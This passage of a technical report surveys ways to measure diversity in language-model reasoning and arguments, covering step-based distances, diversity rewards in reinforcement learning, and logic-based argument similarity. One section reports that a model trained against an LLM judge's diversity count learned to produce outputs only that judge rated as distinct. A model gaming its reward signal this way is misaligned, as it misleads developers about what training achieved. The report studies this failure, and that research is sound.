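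> RPD = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₘ) ÷ m, where dᵢ is the distance from step i of the shorter summary to the nearest step of the longer one

Starting from the shorter summary keeps the score low when one solution is only a more detailed version of the other. That would help with the three-step version of A1, which adds no new reason.

Ju and colleagues tested RPD on 100 problems with at least ten solutions each. Each method selected the two solutions it scored as most different, and an LLM judge decided whether they used different strategies. They did on 53% of problems for RPD, compared with 48% for embeddings of whole summaries, 40% for embeddings of the full solutions and 27% for random choice. Most of RPD's improvement over full-solution embeddings came from summarising, and its five-point lead over whole-summary embeddings could easily be chance.

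The 53% is also hard to reconcile with another of their results. A language model rated all 1,600 problems in the collection and classified 58% as having solutions that all followed essentially one strategy. By that rating, no method could succeed on much more than 42% of the problems, so the two ratings probably used different standards.

RPD did no better than counting shared word pairs when Lee and colleagues tested it on single pairs of solutions. The two studies are compatible, because ten solutions make 45 pairs, and a measure can pick out a suitable extreme pair from those 45 without ranking ordinary pairs well.

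RPD would also understate the difference between A1 and A5. If each sentence counts as a step, the two arguments share their first and last steps, so two of the three distances are 0. With an illustrative distance of 0.5 between the middle sentences, the score is 0.17. A1 and its paraphrase A2 would score higher, at 0.2, if each sentence in A2 were 0.2 from its counterpart in A1. Good summaries would bring A2 closer to A1, but the shared steps would still hide much of the difference between A1 and A5.

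### What more approaches are worth

Lee and colleagues tested whether a variety of approaches helps in repeated sampling, where a model solves a problem many times and a rule picks the final answer. They prompted models to follow particular approaches, then built equal-sized sets of solutions covering one, two or four approaches. The expected accuracy of a single solution was the same in every set. The table shows accuracy when the rule picks the most common answer among 16 solutions.

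| Model | One approach | Two approaches | Four approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.1% | 62.9% | 64.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.0% | 51.4% | 57.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.2% | 69.6% | 71.6% |

A likely reason is that solutions that use the same approach tend to repeat the same mistakes. The benefit was smaller when GPT-4o-mini generated the approaches itself, with the score rising only from 67.4% to 69.8%.

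To benefit from training on different approaches, a model must also be able to carry them out. In a related experiment, Lee and colleagues trained one copy of a model on solutions by three different approaches and another on three presentations of one approach. The first copy outscored the second by 11.7 percentage points on problems whose alternative approaches the original model could carry out. On 30 problems whose alternatives it could not carry out, the difference was 3.5 points, which could be chance.

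### Training for surface variety

Developers often use reinforcement learning to improve a model's mathematics. The model writes several solutions, a program checks the answers, and training makes the correct solutions more likely. This tends to narrow the range of solutions the model writes. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) attributes the narrowing to a feedback loop. A solution that is slightly more common at first appears more often in the samples, receives more of the reward, and becomes more common still.

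They measure variety without an LLM judge or an embedding, using tasks where a program can tell which of several valid solutions a model has given. For a small Qwen model, training reduced variety in 14 of 15 comparisons. Large models also showed little variety. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved each of 128 graph-colouring problems correctly in all eight attempts, but gave an average of only 1.16 different colourings per problem. Different colourings are different answers rather than different lines of reasoning, so this example shows only that the model repeats its answers. Other tasks in the study do compare routes to the same answer.

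Some training methods reward diversity to counteract the narrowing. Lee and colleagues tested DQO, which rewards embeddings that are far apart, and two versions of DIVER, the method from *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*. One version of DIVER rewards low word overlap, and the other rewards equations that appear in no other solution in the group.

The measure is the expected number of approaches among 16 correct solutions to a problem. Fixing the number of correct solutions prevents a model from scoring higher just because it is right more often. The measure also depends on how evenly a model uses its approaches. If 60 of a model's 64 correct solutions use one approach and four use another, a random sample of 16 will miss the rarer approach 31% of the time, so the expected number is 1.69.

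| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-3B, average of three runs | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | – | 1.96 |
| Accuracy only | 1.79 | 1.71 | 1.76 |
| DQO | 1.85 | 1.69 | 1.51 |
| DIVER, word overlap | 1.52 | 1.61 | 1.52 |
| DIVER, equations | 1.88 | 1.75 | 1.57 |

Every trained model used fewer approaches than the untrained one. The small leads over accuracy-only training in the first column are within the variation between runs. For the larger model, all three diversity rewards did worse than accuracy alone. With Claude as the judge, the untrained 3B model scored 2.13 and the trained ones scored between 1.71 and 1.79.

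Meanwhile, DIVER kept up the scores it was rewarding. To find out where the variety came from, Lee and colleagues split the word-overlap score, an average distance over pairs of solutions, into two parts:

> average distance = (share of same-approach pairs × their average distance) + (share of different-approach pairs × their average distance)

The score can rise because the distance grows between solutions with the same approach, because it grows between solutions with different approaches, or because the proportions of these two kinds of pairs change. Between steps 25 and 100 of training, the first cause accounted for 80.6% of the increase. The equation score behaved similarly. Sets of four solutions that used one approach gained many distinct equations, while the number hardly changed in sets that mixed two approaches.

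The 80.6% is less surprising given that the model produces only about one and a half approaches per 16 solutions, so most pairs will share an approach. It is more informative that the rewarded score rose during training while the number of approaches fell. The equivalent for arguments would be a model that learns to write many more versions of A2 and stops producing A5.

### Training on a judge's verdict

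An obvious remedy is to reward the LLM judge's count of approaches directly. Lee and colleagues tried this with a cheaper judge, an open Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. In the main version, the judge grouped solutions by approach, and each correct solution earned a bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of solutions in its group. Eight correct solutions would earn 2.8 in total if they all shared one approach and 4 if they split evenly between two. The researchers then counted approaches with both the Qwen judge and GPT-5.2, which was not used in training.

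| Training of Qwen2.5-3B | Approaches by the Qwen judge | Approaches by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.03 | 2.30 |
| Accuracy only | 1.70 | 1.79 |
| Bonus of 1/√n | 1.66 | 1.43 |
| Smoothed version of 1/√n | 1.79 | 1.50 |
| Bonus of 1/n | 1.71 | 1.49 |

With the main bonus, diversity fell by 18% according to the Qwen judge and by 38% according to GPT-5.2. A researcher who used only the Qwen judge might have reported that the smoothed bonus worked, since it scored 1.79 against 1.70 for accuracy-only training. GPT-5.2 scored all three bonuses below accuracy-only training. It found more approaches than the Qwen judge before training but fewer afterwards. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to write solutions that only the judge it was trained against rated as distinct.

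The experiment used only one size of model. The human labels that support GPT-5.2's judgments cover only solutions by untrained models, so GPT-5.2 could be wrong about some of the trained model's output. Its disagreement with the Qwen judge would still be a reason not to accept that judge's count.

The problem extends to any diversity score used as a training target. A score that measures wording can partly track reasoning in ordinary texts, but training can break this link because rewording a solution is easier than finding another method. Training also makes a judge's mistakes more harmful. If the judge wrongly counts a few pairs of solutions as different in an ordinary sample, the count is slightly too high, but training rewards the model for producing more such pairs. A quality check such as the one in *Forty Shades of Blue* excludes nonsense but doesn't remove the incentive, because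 a competent paraphrase such as A2 would still pass.

Anyone who trains a model for diversity should therefore evaluate the result with a measure that the training did not use, and preferably have people read some of the texts. Using a score to pick the most diverse of many generated sets carries a milder form of the same risk, because errors in the score may be part of the reason a set ranks first.

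Several methods have had better results, including one that bases its reward on a judge's verdict. Hu and colleagues used a larger model from the same family to group solutions by method, and in training gave more weight to correct solutions from small groups. For 20 problems from a difficult competition, they sorted published human solutions into methods and counted how many of these appeared in 32 attempts by the model. The trained model covered more methods than the original model on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem, it found all five known methods, while the original found two. But only correct attempts counted, and the study didn't compare the model with one trained only for accuracy, so better accuracy alone could have raised coverage. Lee and colleagues' measure removes the advantage of higher accuracy, which may explain part of the difference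 between the two results.

In *ROAM-GRPO*, Duan and Thomson (2026) use the judge as a filter. When a model solves a problem correctly in all eight attempts, they ask it for a different method, and the judge checks that the new solution is sound and distinct. The model then learns to imitate one accepted solution alongside an ordinary one. Among correct solutions to MATH problems, a different judge, Claude Opus 5.5, later found an average of 0.25 more methods per problem than after ordinary training, and 0.10 more on a harder set. But at one point in training, the model was right on its first attempt only 55.5% of the time on MATH, compared with 69.7% for ordinary training. The model can also pick up the first judge's preferences, since that judge still chooses what it imitates, though measuring the gain with a second judge makes it more credible.

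Other methods don't use a judge during training. d'Aliberti and colleagues store one checked example of each solution the model has found and train on all of them equally, which raised both accuracy and variety. *EliteReplay* (2026) identifies strategies in computer code by the program's structure instead of its text. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, reward a model for spreading its probability over correct solutions only. They compared it with a model given ordinary training, using problems both could solve and equal numbers of correct solutions, and theirs used more distinct strategies. Their reward still counts every different text, even a paraphrase, as a separate solution, and they accept that strategies need a separate measurement.

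### From mathematics to moral arguments

A1, A2 and A4 show that shared scaffolding and paraphrase affect moral and political arguments. The danger of rewarding a model for its diversity score should also apply to these arguments, and may be greater than in mathematics. A program can discard wrong mathematical solutions before anyone counts the approaches, but no program can discard bad arguments about buying meat, so a model rewarded for new arguments could supply bad ones.

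The benefit of repeated sampling carries over less well from mathematics to arguments. The most common answer to a mathematics problem is either right or wrong, and variety among the solutions helps by making the right answer more likely to be the most common. Five of the texts A1 to A6 conclude that buying factory-farmed meat is wrong and one concludes that it is not, but this split reflects only how the examples were chosen.

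Mathematicians also have established names for many methods and large archives of worked solutions. Yang and colleagues used such an archive to list 217 strategies for 80 problems. When four leading models were asked for several strategies per problem, each produced between 110 and 184 valid ones, and together they produced 50 that were not on the list. A similar list for a moral question would be harder to make and to agree on, because its compilers would have to decide which arguments are good enough to include.

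*Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the closest moral parallel among the training studies, shows how this can confuse the results. The researchers trained models on moral dilemmas, with rewards based on human-written lists of criteria. They plotted the embeddings of 500 highly rewarded responses per question and found that the moral responses clustered more tightly than the mathematical ones. They concluded that moral reasoning does not necessarily need training methods that preserve diversity.

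Embeddings are weak evidence for this because they separated approaches in mathematics poorly. The researchers' reading of six responses to one dilemma is more convincing. A fashion blogger must decide whether to praise a poor dress in return for career opportunities. All six responses weigh much the same advantages and disadvantages, then recommend an honest but constructive review and a private word with the brand. But the reward may have made the responses similar. A mathematics checker accepts any route to the right answer, while a list of criteria can favour responses that mention particular considerations. The study therefore can't show whether the dilemma has few good arguments or whether the criteria reward only some of them.

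Lee and colleagues' definition would also need changing before a judge could apply it to arguments. Every solution to a mathematics problem starts from the same given facts, so the definition covers tools, set-up and viewpoint but not new facts. A1 and A4 both apply a rule against paying for harm without a good reason, and one sentence could explain how both work. A judge following the mathematical instructions might well count them as one argument, even though they give different reasons.

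## Comparing premises and conclusions

A1 and A4 start from different facts, which a program can detect by splitting each text into premises and a conclusion and comparing the parts. *Measuring Similarity between Logical Arguments* (Amgoud and David, 2018) gives a way to do this for arguments written in formal logic. Amgoud and David wanted to prevent double counting. Some programs that reason with conflicting information weaken a claim a little for every argument against it, so they weaken it too much when several of those arguments repeat one another. A diversity score that counts a paraphrase as a new argument double-counts in much the same way.

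### Arguments as logicians define them

Amgoud and David take their definition of an argument from earlier work in logic. An argument is a set of premises and a conclusion that meet three conditions. The premises must be consistent, meaning they can all be true together, and they must entail the conclusion. None of them can be redundant, so if any premise is removed, the rest no longer entail the conclusion.

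Two arguments are equivalent if their premises match one to one and their conclusions match. Two statements match when each entails the other, even if their wording differs.

Matching premises one at a time is stricter than checking whether two sets of premises imply the same things overall. Suppose one argument uses rain as evidence that the streets are wet, and another uses wet streets as evidence that it rained. Matching their premises distinguishes the two arguments, but grouping whole texts by mutual entailment can miss the difference.

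### A score for partial overlap

Most pairs of arguments are neither equivalent nor completely different, so Amgoud and David also define a similarity between 0 and 1. It is a weighted sum of the overlap in premises and the overlap in conclusions:

> similarity = w × (premises in common ÷ different premises in the two arguments) + (1 − w) × (consequences in common ÷ different consequences of the two conclusions)

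The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes the premises matter more. The consequences of a conclusion are the claims it entails about its own subject matter, each listed once.

This version comes from David's 2021 doctoral thesis. The 2018 paper compares conclusions by the situations in which they are true, which can give a different number. Heldring and Torres use the example of "The earth is round" and "The earth is round and blue". The longer statement has four consequences: the earth is round, it is blue, it is one or the other, and it is both. The shorter one has only the first, so the overlap is one quarter. In the 2018 version the overlap is one half, because the longer statement is true in one of the two situations where the shorter one is true.

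Both versions give two arguments a similarity of 1 if and only if they are equivalent. The order of comparison makes no difference, and equivalent arguments are equally similar to any third argument. An additional shared premise or a closer match between the conclusions raises the score if everything else stays the same. Renaming every statement consistently leaves the score unchanged, so vocabulary has no effect once someone has established which statements match. The formula cannot establish which statements match.

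### The six arguments scored

A1 has three stated premises: factory farming makes animals suffer severely, paying for severe suffering is wrong without a good reason, and taste is not a good reason. All three also appear in A2, if we ignore small differences such as "agony" versus "severe suffering". With equal weights (w = 0.5), the scores are as follows.

| Pair | Premises in common | Overlap of conclusions | Similarity |
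|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 (reworded) | 3 of 3 | 1 | 1 |
| A1 and A3 (one chicken) | 2 of 4 | 1 | 0.75 |
| A1 and A4 (new facts) | 1 of 5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| A1 and A5 (new pattern) | 1 of 5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| A1 and A6 (opposite conclusion) | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0 |

This is the first score in the report to put the paraphrase closer to A1 than the distinct arguments are. Word overlap put A4 much closer to A1 than it put A2.

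Any two arguments with the same conclusion have a similarity of at least 0.5, even if they have no premise in common. Most sets of generated arguments contain many texts for the same conclusion, so this minimum makes them look repetitive. Thirty arguments that shared a conclusion but no premises would have a Vendi score of only 10.2. Raising the premise weight w to 0.9 lowers the minimum to 0.1 and raises the Vendi score to 27.5. For a set with a single conclusion, there is little reason to give the conclusion half the weight.

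The statement about one chicken doesn't entail the general statement about animals, so it counts as a new premise and A3 scores 0.75. The formula doesn't determine whether the chicken should instead be read as an illustration of the general statement. Someone who reads it that way would have to replace it with the general statement before scoring, and A3 would then score 1.

A4 and A5 get the same score for different reasons. A4 shares the premise about taste with A1, and A5 shares the premise about suffering with A1. The formula doesn't include the inference pattern, so a new pattern affects the score only by bringing in new premises.

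A6 scores 0 against A1 even though it repeats A1's statement about suffering. A6's conclusion follows from its other two premises, that one purchase changes nothing and that buying something is not wrong if it makes no difference. The definition therefore excludes the statement about suffering as redundant, which fits the natural reading of it as a concession. A program that kept the statement would give the pair 0.1. But a score of 0 doesn't show that the two arguments disagree, since A1 would also score 0 against an argument about road tolls.

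The measure gives an odd result for a text that keeps A1's premises and concludes both that buying the meat is wrong and that the wrong is serious. This text and A1 score 0.63 with the consequence version, hardly more than A1 and A4 do, and 0.75 with the 2018 version. Someone collecting reasons would probably want a score near 1, because the text offers no new reason.

### Where one premise ends

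The table treats "Paying for severe suffering is wrong without a good reason, and taste is not a good reason" as two premises, though it is one sentence. If it counts as one premise, A1 has two premises instead of three, and its similarity to A4 falls to 0.5 because the combined premises differ. Its similarity to A3 becomes 0.67, and to A5, which still has three premises, 0.63. A new illustration and a new line of reasoning then look almost equally close to A1, only because of how the sentence is divided.

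Amgoud and David address this problem in *Similarity Measures based on Compiled Arguments* (2021). They consider three arguments for the conclusion "p and q". The first has p and q as separate premises, the second has the single premise "p and q", and the third has the single premise "p and q and r", where r plays no part in the reasoning. All three give the same grounds, but Amgoud and David's original measure gave every pair a similarity score of 0.5.

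Their repair splits each premise into the smallest statements that "and" can join, then removes any that the conclusion doesn't need. All three pairs then score 1. With splitting alone, the argument containing r scores only 0.83 against each of the other two.

The repair also separates independent reasons. If a text said that p and q are true and that each implies r, the method would produce two smaller arguments for r, one from p and one from q. It would likewise split a paragraph that joined the facts of A1 and A4 before a single "so", wherever the writer put the paragraph breaks. But the method needs the logical form of every sentence, which ordinary texts don't include.

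### A valid kernel

The Vendi score requires a positive semidefinite kernel, meaning a similarity measure whose matrices never have negative eigenvalues. The earlier yes-or-no judgements about A1, A4 and A5 did not meet this condition.

Heldring and Torres prove that Amgoud and David's measure is a valid kernel. They represent each argument as two finite sets, its premises and the consequences of its conclusion, counting equivalent statements once. For any two finite sets, the size of the intersection divided by the size of the union was already known to be a valid kernel. The measure is a positively weighted sum of two of these ratios, one for premises and one for consequences, and such a sum is also a valid kernel.

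With the similarities worked out by hand above, the Vendi score is 1.41 for A1, A2 and A3, and 2.22 for A1, A4 and A5. The working count is one argument for the first set and three for the second. The Vendi scores don't equal these counts, but they put the two sets in the right order, unlike distinct-2 and self-BLEU.

Heldring and Torres use the same proof to derive what they call logical embeddings. A logical embedding represents an argument by its similarities to the other arguments in a collection, compressed into a shorter list of numbers. In theory, two arguments have the same logical embedding only if they are equivalent.

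### Sorting 1,137 arguments

Applying the theory requires a program that finds the premises. Heldring and Torres used a language model to extract each argument's conclusion, then its premises, and then the separate claims within the conclusion. To compare two statements, they used a language model to judge whether each implied the other. They counted the statements as equivalent if the implication held in both directions.

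Heldring and Torres tested logical embeddings on 1,137 short arguments about doping, vaccines and cryptocurrencies. They trained several standard classifiers to predict a label from the embeddings of 70% of the arguments, then measured the classifiers' F1 on the other 30%. The table compares logical embeddings with those from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small.

| Classifier | Logical, statements matched separately for each pair | Logical, statements matched once for the whole collection | OpenAI embeddings |
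|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.842 | 0.848 | 0.826 |
| Lasso | 0.883 | 0.851 | 0.837 |
| Ridge | 0.869 | 0.853 | 0.780 |
| Neural network | 0.884 | 0.840 | 0.872 |
| Random forest | 0.857 | 0.829 | 0.840 |

The main version, in the first column of scores, beat the OpenAI embeddings with all five classifiers. But the proof doesn't cover this version, which tests statements for equivalence separately for each pair of arguments. Two premises can therefore count as the same in one comparison and different in another, and Heldring and Torres acknowledge that this makes negative eigenvalues possible.

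The version with a single matching for the whole collection meets the proof's conditions, but it performed worse than the OpenAI embeddings with two of the five classifiers. It was also harder to build, because chains of statements, each judged equivalent to the next, merged most of the connected statements into four huge groups. Heldring and Torres split these groups repeatedly until none had more than 20 members. That limit is a practical choice, and a different limit could change which arguments are counted as sharing a premise. A researcher who wants a Vendi score has to use this version or repair the other one.

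Some of the differences in the table are also small for a test on about 340 arguments. Heldring and Torres set the length of the logical embeddings to 100 numbers because that gave the highest F1, apparently on the test arguments themselves, which would favour their method. The logical embeddings drew on a language model's judgement of individual statements, while the OpenAI embeddings came from a small model that processed each text once. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from the logic and how much from the language model.

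### Predicting a side

Heldring and Torres don't say which label the classifiers predicted. It was almost certainly stance, since they describe the dataset as arguments for or against several topics and say their method separates the two sides.

If so, the test is weak evidence about paraphrase. Stance depends mainly on the conclusion, which accounts for half of the similarity score, so an embedding that ignored premises could still do well. A classifier can also put A1 and A2 on the same side when their embeddings are far apart, as long as both are on the correct side of its boundary. It would also put A4 and A5 on that side, which is correct for stance. Tone can also reveal stance. *Improving Neural Argumentative Stance Classification in Controversial Topics with Emotion-Lexicon Features*, a 2026 paper, states that emotional framing often reveals a writer's position more reliably than the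 propositional content alone.

A more direct test would check whether paraphrases score close to 1 and whether arguments with new premises score clearly lower. Heldring and Torres report a result relevant to the first question. For the 427 arguments about doping, they compared their logical measure with the scores of a language model that read both arguments in each pair in full and rated their logical overlap. The language model scored 98.5% of pairs above zero, while the logical measure scored only 7.0% above zero.

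The 7% figure is suspiciously low, although Heldring and Torres regard it as a sign of selectivity and the language model was surely too generous. If all the arguments on each side had the same conclusion, at least half of the pairs would share a conclusion and score 0.5 or more. Either the language model extracted narrower conclusions, such as that doping is unfair to athletes who refuse it, or it failed to match conclusions that mean the same thing. In both cases, a Vendi score based on these similarities could come close to counting texts instead of arguments.

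### Looking inside the sentences

The measure treats each statement as a single unit, so it does not detect that "paying for severe suffering is wrong without a good reason" and "paying for a deadly risk to people is wrong without a good reason" have the same form. *A Context-Sensitive Multi-Level Similarity Framework for First-Order Logic Arguments* (David, Delobelle and Mailly, 2026) uses a richer logic that represents the things a sentence mentions and the relations between them. Its method first compares the names of these things and relations, then simple statements built from them, then combinations of statements, and finally whole sets of premises or conclusions.

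The main example David and colleagues give is a pair of sentences, "A dog is teasing a monkey at the zoo" and "A monkey is teasing a dog at the zoo". Sentence-BERT gives the pair a similarity of 0.985. The new method gives 0.628, close to the average human rating of 0.630. This match means little, because David and colleagues set the weights by hand and put 90% of the weight on the statement about teasing. They describe their results as a few examples, not a formal evaluation.

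They also compare three short arguments about the animals. The first concludes from the dog's teasing that the dog is dominant or playful. The other two both start from mutual teasing, but the second concludes that the animals are playing and the third that they may be in conflict. When premises and conclusions have equal weight, the second argument is slightly closer to the third (0.783) than to the first (0.776). The order reverses when the premises have less than about 47% of the weight, so an analyst could choose a weight to produce either result.

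One version of the framework compares names with Sentence-BERT, which rates "house" as closer to "apartment" than to "banana". This should help show that A1 and A4 have a similar form. It also reintroduces the weakness of embeddings, because different phrases with the same meaning, such as David and colleagues' example of "not even" and "odd", don't reach a similarity of 1. A2 would therefore probably score below 1 against A1, unless the program that translated the texts into logic happened to use the same names for both. The other version counts names as alike only if they are identical. It guarantees a score of 1 for equivalent arguments and for no others, but depends even more on the translation. David and colleagues translated with OpenAI's GPT-4o and leave testing its accuracy to future work.

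An earlier approach compared graphs of sentence meaning instead of using formal logic. In *Explainable Unsupervised Argument Similarity Rating with Abstract Meaning Representation and Conclusion Generation* (2021), Opitz, Heinisch and colleagues used a program to turn each argument into a graph. The points are concepts, and the labelled links show how they relate, such as who does what to whom. The graphs for "Alcohol leads to depression" and "depression leads to alcohol" contain the same concepts, but the links run in opposite directions.

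They tested the graphs on the labelled pairs from Reimers and colleagues. Since most of those texts don't state a conclusion, a language model wrote one for each, and the conclusion counted for 5% of the similarity. The best version, which gave extra weight to shared concepts, had an F1 of 0.687, compared with 0.654 for BERT embeddings and 0.783 for people. A version that gave extra weight to the links scored only 0.611, about the same as tf-idf. The generated conclusions improved the scores by less than 0.01.

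Individual features showed the same pattern. Overlap in concepts had a correlation of 0.49 with the human ratings, compared with 0.40 for the roles that concepts play and 0.04 for negation. Opitz and colleagues point out that writers can also express negation through opposites such as "harmless", which the graphs don't mark as negations. The correlation for negation may also be low because the ratings mostly record what point a sentence is about. A method that detected reversed reasoning perfectly would gain little on such a test, so the results don't show that structure is unimportant for telling arguments apart.

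### Errors before the formula

The six worked scores depend on a person reading the texts and deciding which premises match. A program can err at each of these steps, and its errors usually make paraphrases look like new arguments.

Recent accuracy figures cover claims better than premises. *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026) tested whether language models could identify claims in 294 sentences from scholarly texts. A majority vote of three models had an F1 of 0.864, and all the models tended to find more claims per sentence than people did. These figures don't show how well the models would find the premises of a moral argument, where one extra premise can change the similarity score. If a program finds a fourth premise in A1 but only three in A2, their similarity drops from 1 to 0.88.

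Finding where a premise begins and ends is another source of error. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) reports that this was the main bottleneck in its system, which improved substantially when people marked the passages in advance. A passage counted as correct only if it matched the human version exactly, so a premise with one extra word would fail even though it was still good enough to compare with other premises. A boundary that joins two premises or cuts one in half does more harm to the comparison, as A1's second sentence showed.

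Once it has the premises, the program must determine which ones match. Heldring and Torres cite studies in which entailment models exceed 90% accuracy on standard collections of sentence pairs, but each similarity score depends on several classifications. For A1 and A2 to score 1, the model must find entailment in both directions for three pairs of premises and one pair of conclusions, which takes eight correct classifications. If each were right 90% of the time and the errors were independent, all eight would be right only 43% of the time. A single error lowers the similarity to 0.75 if it concerns a premise and to 0.5 if it concerns the conclusion. In the second case, the paraphrase scores as less similar to A1 than A4 does.

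Models can also match statements that differ in meaning. Heldring and Torres illustrate their method with two arguments about vaccination, which score 0.75. The language model judged their conclusions equivalent, although one opposes mandatory vaccination and the other opposes imposing it on people with religious objections. A law that required vaccination but exempted religious objectors would fit the second conclusion but not the first. The model also matched the premise that forced vaccination violates personal convictions with the premise that respecting bodily autonomy is fundamental to personal freedom. Someone could easily accept one and reject the other.

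Stricter instructions would prevent such matches, but they could also separate A1 from A2. Heldring and Torres told the model to judge implication in context, so that "ruler" and "king" may refer to the same person. Recognising paraphrases requires some leniency of this kind. The right amount depends on which differences matter to the person counting, so a general accuracy figure for entailment isn't enough to determine it.

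The number of judgements is also a practical obstacle. For a thousand texts with three premises each, comparing every premise with those of every other text in both directions would take about nine million judgements. Grouping identical statements first would reduce the work, and a fast filter could remove pairs that obviously differ, though it might also remove paraphrases such as A2.

### Premises that nobody stated

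A1 isn't yet an argument under the logicians' definition, because its stated premises don't entail its conclusion. It leaves out the premises that buying the meat pays for what happens on factory farms and that buyers have no reason other than taste. Such omissions are normal. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) lists identifying implicit premises as one of the requirements of classifying arguments, and Ajjour and colleagues include several tasks in which a model must write the statement that connects a premise to a conclusion.

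Heldring and Torres asked their language model to extract stated premises but not to supply missing ones. Their measure therefore often compares incomplete arguments, which don't meet the definition it is based on. The kernel proof still holds because it requires only finite sets of statements, but a score of 1 then means only that the stated parts of two arguments match. Their unstated premises may differ.

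In *DeepA2*, Betz and Richardson (2021) trained a language model to rebuild texts as valid arguments by inserting missing premises and conclusions. Filling these gaps changes the similarity scores. Adding the same two missing premises to A1 and A4 means they share three of seven premises, which raises their similarity from 0.6 to 0.71. A5 also needs the premise about payment, along with two of its own: that cases without a relevant difference deserve the same verdict, and that what holds for pigs holds for other farmed animals. It then shares two of nine premises with A1, for a similarity of 0.61. Only the added sentences, which neither text contains, break the tie between new facts and a new pattern.

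A model could also add different unstated premises to two paraphrases. If it gave A1 a premise about causing harm and A2 a premise about rewarding cruelty, and added nothing else, their similarity would fall to 0.8. This is another reason to compare only the stated premises, even though that departs from the definition.

Some arguments don't entail their conclusions even when fully stated. Amgoud notes in *Evaluation of Analogical Arguments by Choquet Integral* that arguments by analogy are not deductively valid but can still make their conclusions very probable. The same is true of generalising from a sample. In the earlier example of balls drawn from a bag, one person generalises from the draws and another infers the best explanation for them. They state the same premises and conclusion, so the similarity is 1, although Simard Smith and Moldovan would count two arguments.

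An analyst can make A5 valid by adding the premises about like cases and other animals. But the resulting argument applies general rules to a particular practice, much as A1 does, and the analogy between dogs and pigs appears only among its premises.

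## Comparing patterns of inference

A score that compares premises and conclusions rates A4 and A5 as equally similar to A1, although only A5 changes the inference pattern. To detect that difference, a score needs some description of the step from premises to conclusion.

### Warrants, schemes and a periodic table

In 1958 the philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed dividing an argument into parts by function. The data are the facts a speaker offers, the claim is what they want to establish, and the warrant is a general statement that justifies moving from the data to the claim. If someone infers that a shop is shut because it is Sunday, the warrant is that this shop shuts on Sundays. A1 states a warrant, that paying for severe suffering is wrong without a good reason. Speakers often leave the warrant out, as A5 does when it assumes that cases with no relevant difference deserve the same verdict.

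Comparing warrants separates A5 from A1, but it separates A4 from A1 only if we state the warrants narrowly, as "paying for severe suffering is wrong without a good reason" and "paying for a deadly risk to people is wrong without a good reason". Both follow from a wider rule against paying for serious harm, and if we state the warrant as that rule, A4 and A1 share it. The definition of a warrant gives no reason to prefer the narrow version or the wide one.

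Douglas Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno approached the problem by compiling a catalogue. It contains about sixty argumentation schemes, which are templates for common kinds of reasoning. Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Understand Argument Schemes?*, and *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025) describe several of them, including these:

- **Consequences.** An action would have bad consequences, so nobody should do it. The same scheme covers good consequences and recommendations.
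- **Analogy.** Two cases are similar and something is true of one, so it is true of the other.
- **Verbal classification.** A case belongs to a class to which a general rule applies, so the rule applies to the case.

Arguments of these kinds give a reason to accept the conclusion unless someone finds an exception. Each scheme therefore comes with critical questions about the usual ways such an argument can fail. For verbal classification, a critic can ask whether the classification is accurate and whether the rule covers every case in the class.

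Walton drew his catalogue from arguments people use. Jean Wagemans instead derived his Periodic Table of Arguments from three questions, which *Annotating Argument Schemes* (Visser, Lawrence and colleagues, 2020) explains.

1. Is the argument first-order or second-order? A second-order argument has a premise about another statement as a whole, for example that Einstein said it.
2. Do the premise and conclusion share a subject or a predicate? "He was speeding, because he left skid marks" keeps the subject and changes what it says about him, so Wagemans calls it a predicate argument. A subject argument keeps the predicate and changes the subject.
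3. Is the conclusion a statement of fact, value or policy, and which of these is the premise?

The first two questions have two answers each and the third has nine, which gives 2 × 2 × 9 = 36 types.

### The six arguments by pattern

The table shows one way to label the six texts. The second column follows the earlier description of A1 as a general moral rule applied to a practice.

| Text | Walton's scheme | Another scheme that fits | Wagemans's type |
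|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2 | Verbal classification | Consequences | Predicate, value from fact |
| A3 | Verbal classification | Example | Predicate, value from fact |
| A4 | Verbal classification | Consequences | Predicate, value from fact |
| A5 | Analogy | Verbal classification | Subject, value from value |
| A6 | Verbal classification | Consequences, if having none counts | Predicate, value from fact |

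All six are first-order arguments. Applying Wagemans's types required some rewriting, because his table allows only one premise and A1 has three. A1's first premise is also about factory farming rather than buying meat. The label applies to A1 reworded as "Buying factory-farmed meat is wrong, because it pays for severe suffering."

Both systems distinguish A5 from A1, whereas premise overlap could not tell that difference from a change of facts. But both put A4 and A6 in the same category as A1. Counting patterns would give a total of only two for the six texts, and also distinguishing by conclusion would raise it to three. A tester who used that count would miss the argument about drug-resistant bacteria.

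Premises and patterns therefore need to be compared together:

| | Same pattern as A1 | Different pattern |
|---|---|---|
| All premises shared | A2 | None of the six |
| Some premises shared | A3, A4 | A5 |
| No premises shared | A6 | None of the six |

None of the six belongs in the top right cell, but the two ways of reasoning from the balls drawn from a bag would go there.

The coarseness is just as clear in real debates. Visser and colleagues labelled 505 arguments from the first Clinton-Trump presidential debate of 2016. The arguments that fitted Walton's catalogue used only 38 schemes. Of these arguments, 81 were arguments from example, which a count of schemes would wrongly treat as one argument.

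Narrower schemes can reduce the problem. *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment* (2024) introduces schemes for ethics, including one for arguing that an action is prohibited because it violates an established right. A4 could be rewritten to fit this scheme by appealing to a right to life, but A1 would fit only if animals had established rights. By contrast, *Dialogue Types, Argumentation Schemes, and Mathematical Practice* (2020) reports Walton's view that every defeasible scheme is in principle a version of one pattern: if A, then usually B; A; so presumably B. All six texts would then share a pattern. The number of patterns counted can therefore rise from one as the schemes get narrower, and using very narrow schemes amounts to comparing premises again.

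### Texts that fit two schemes

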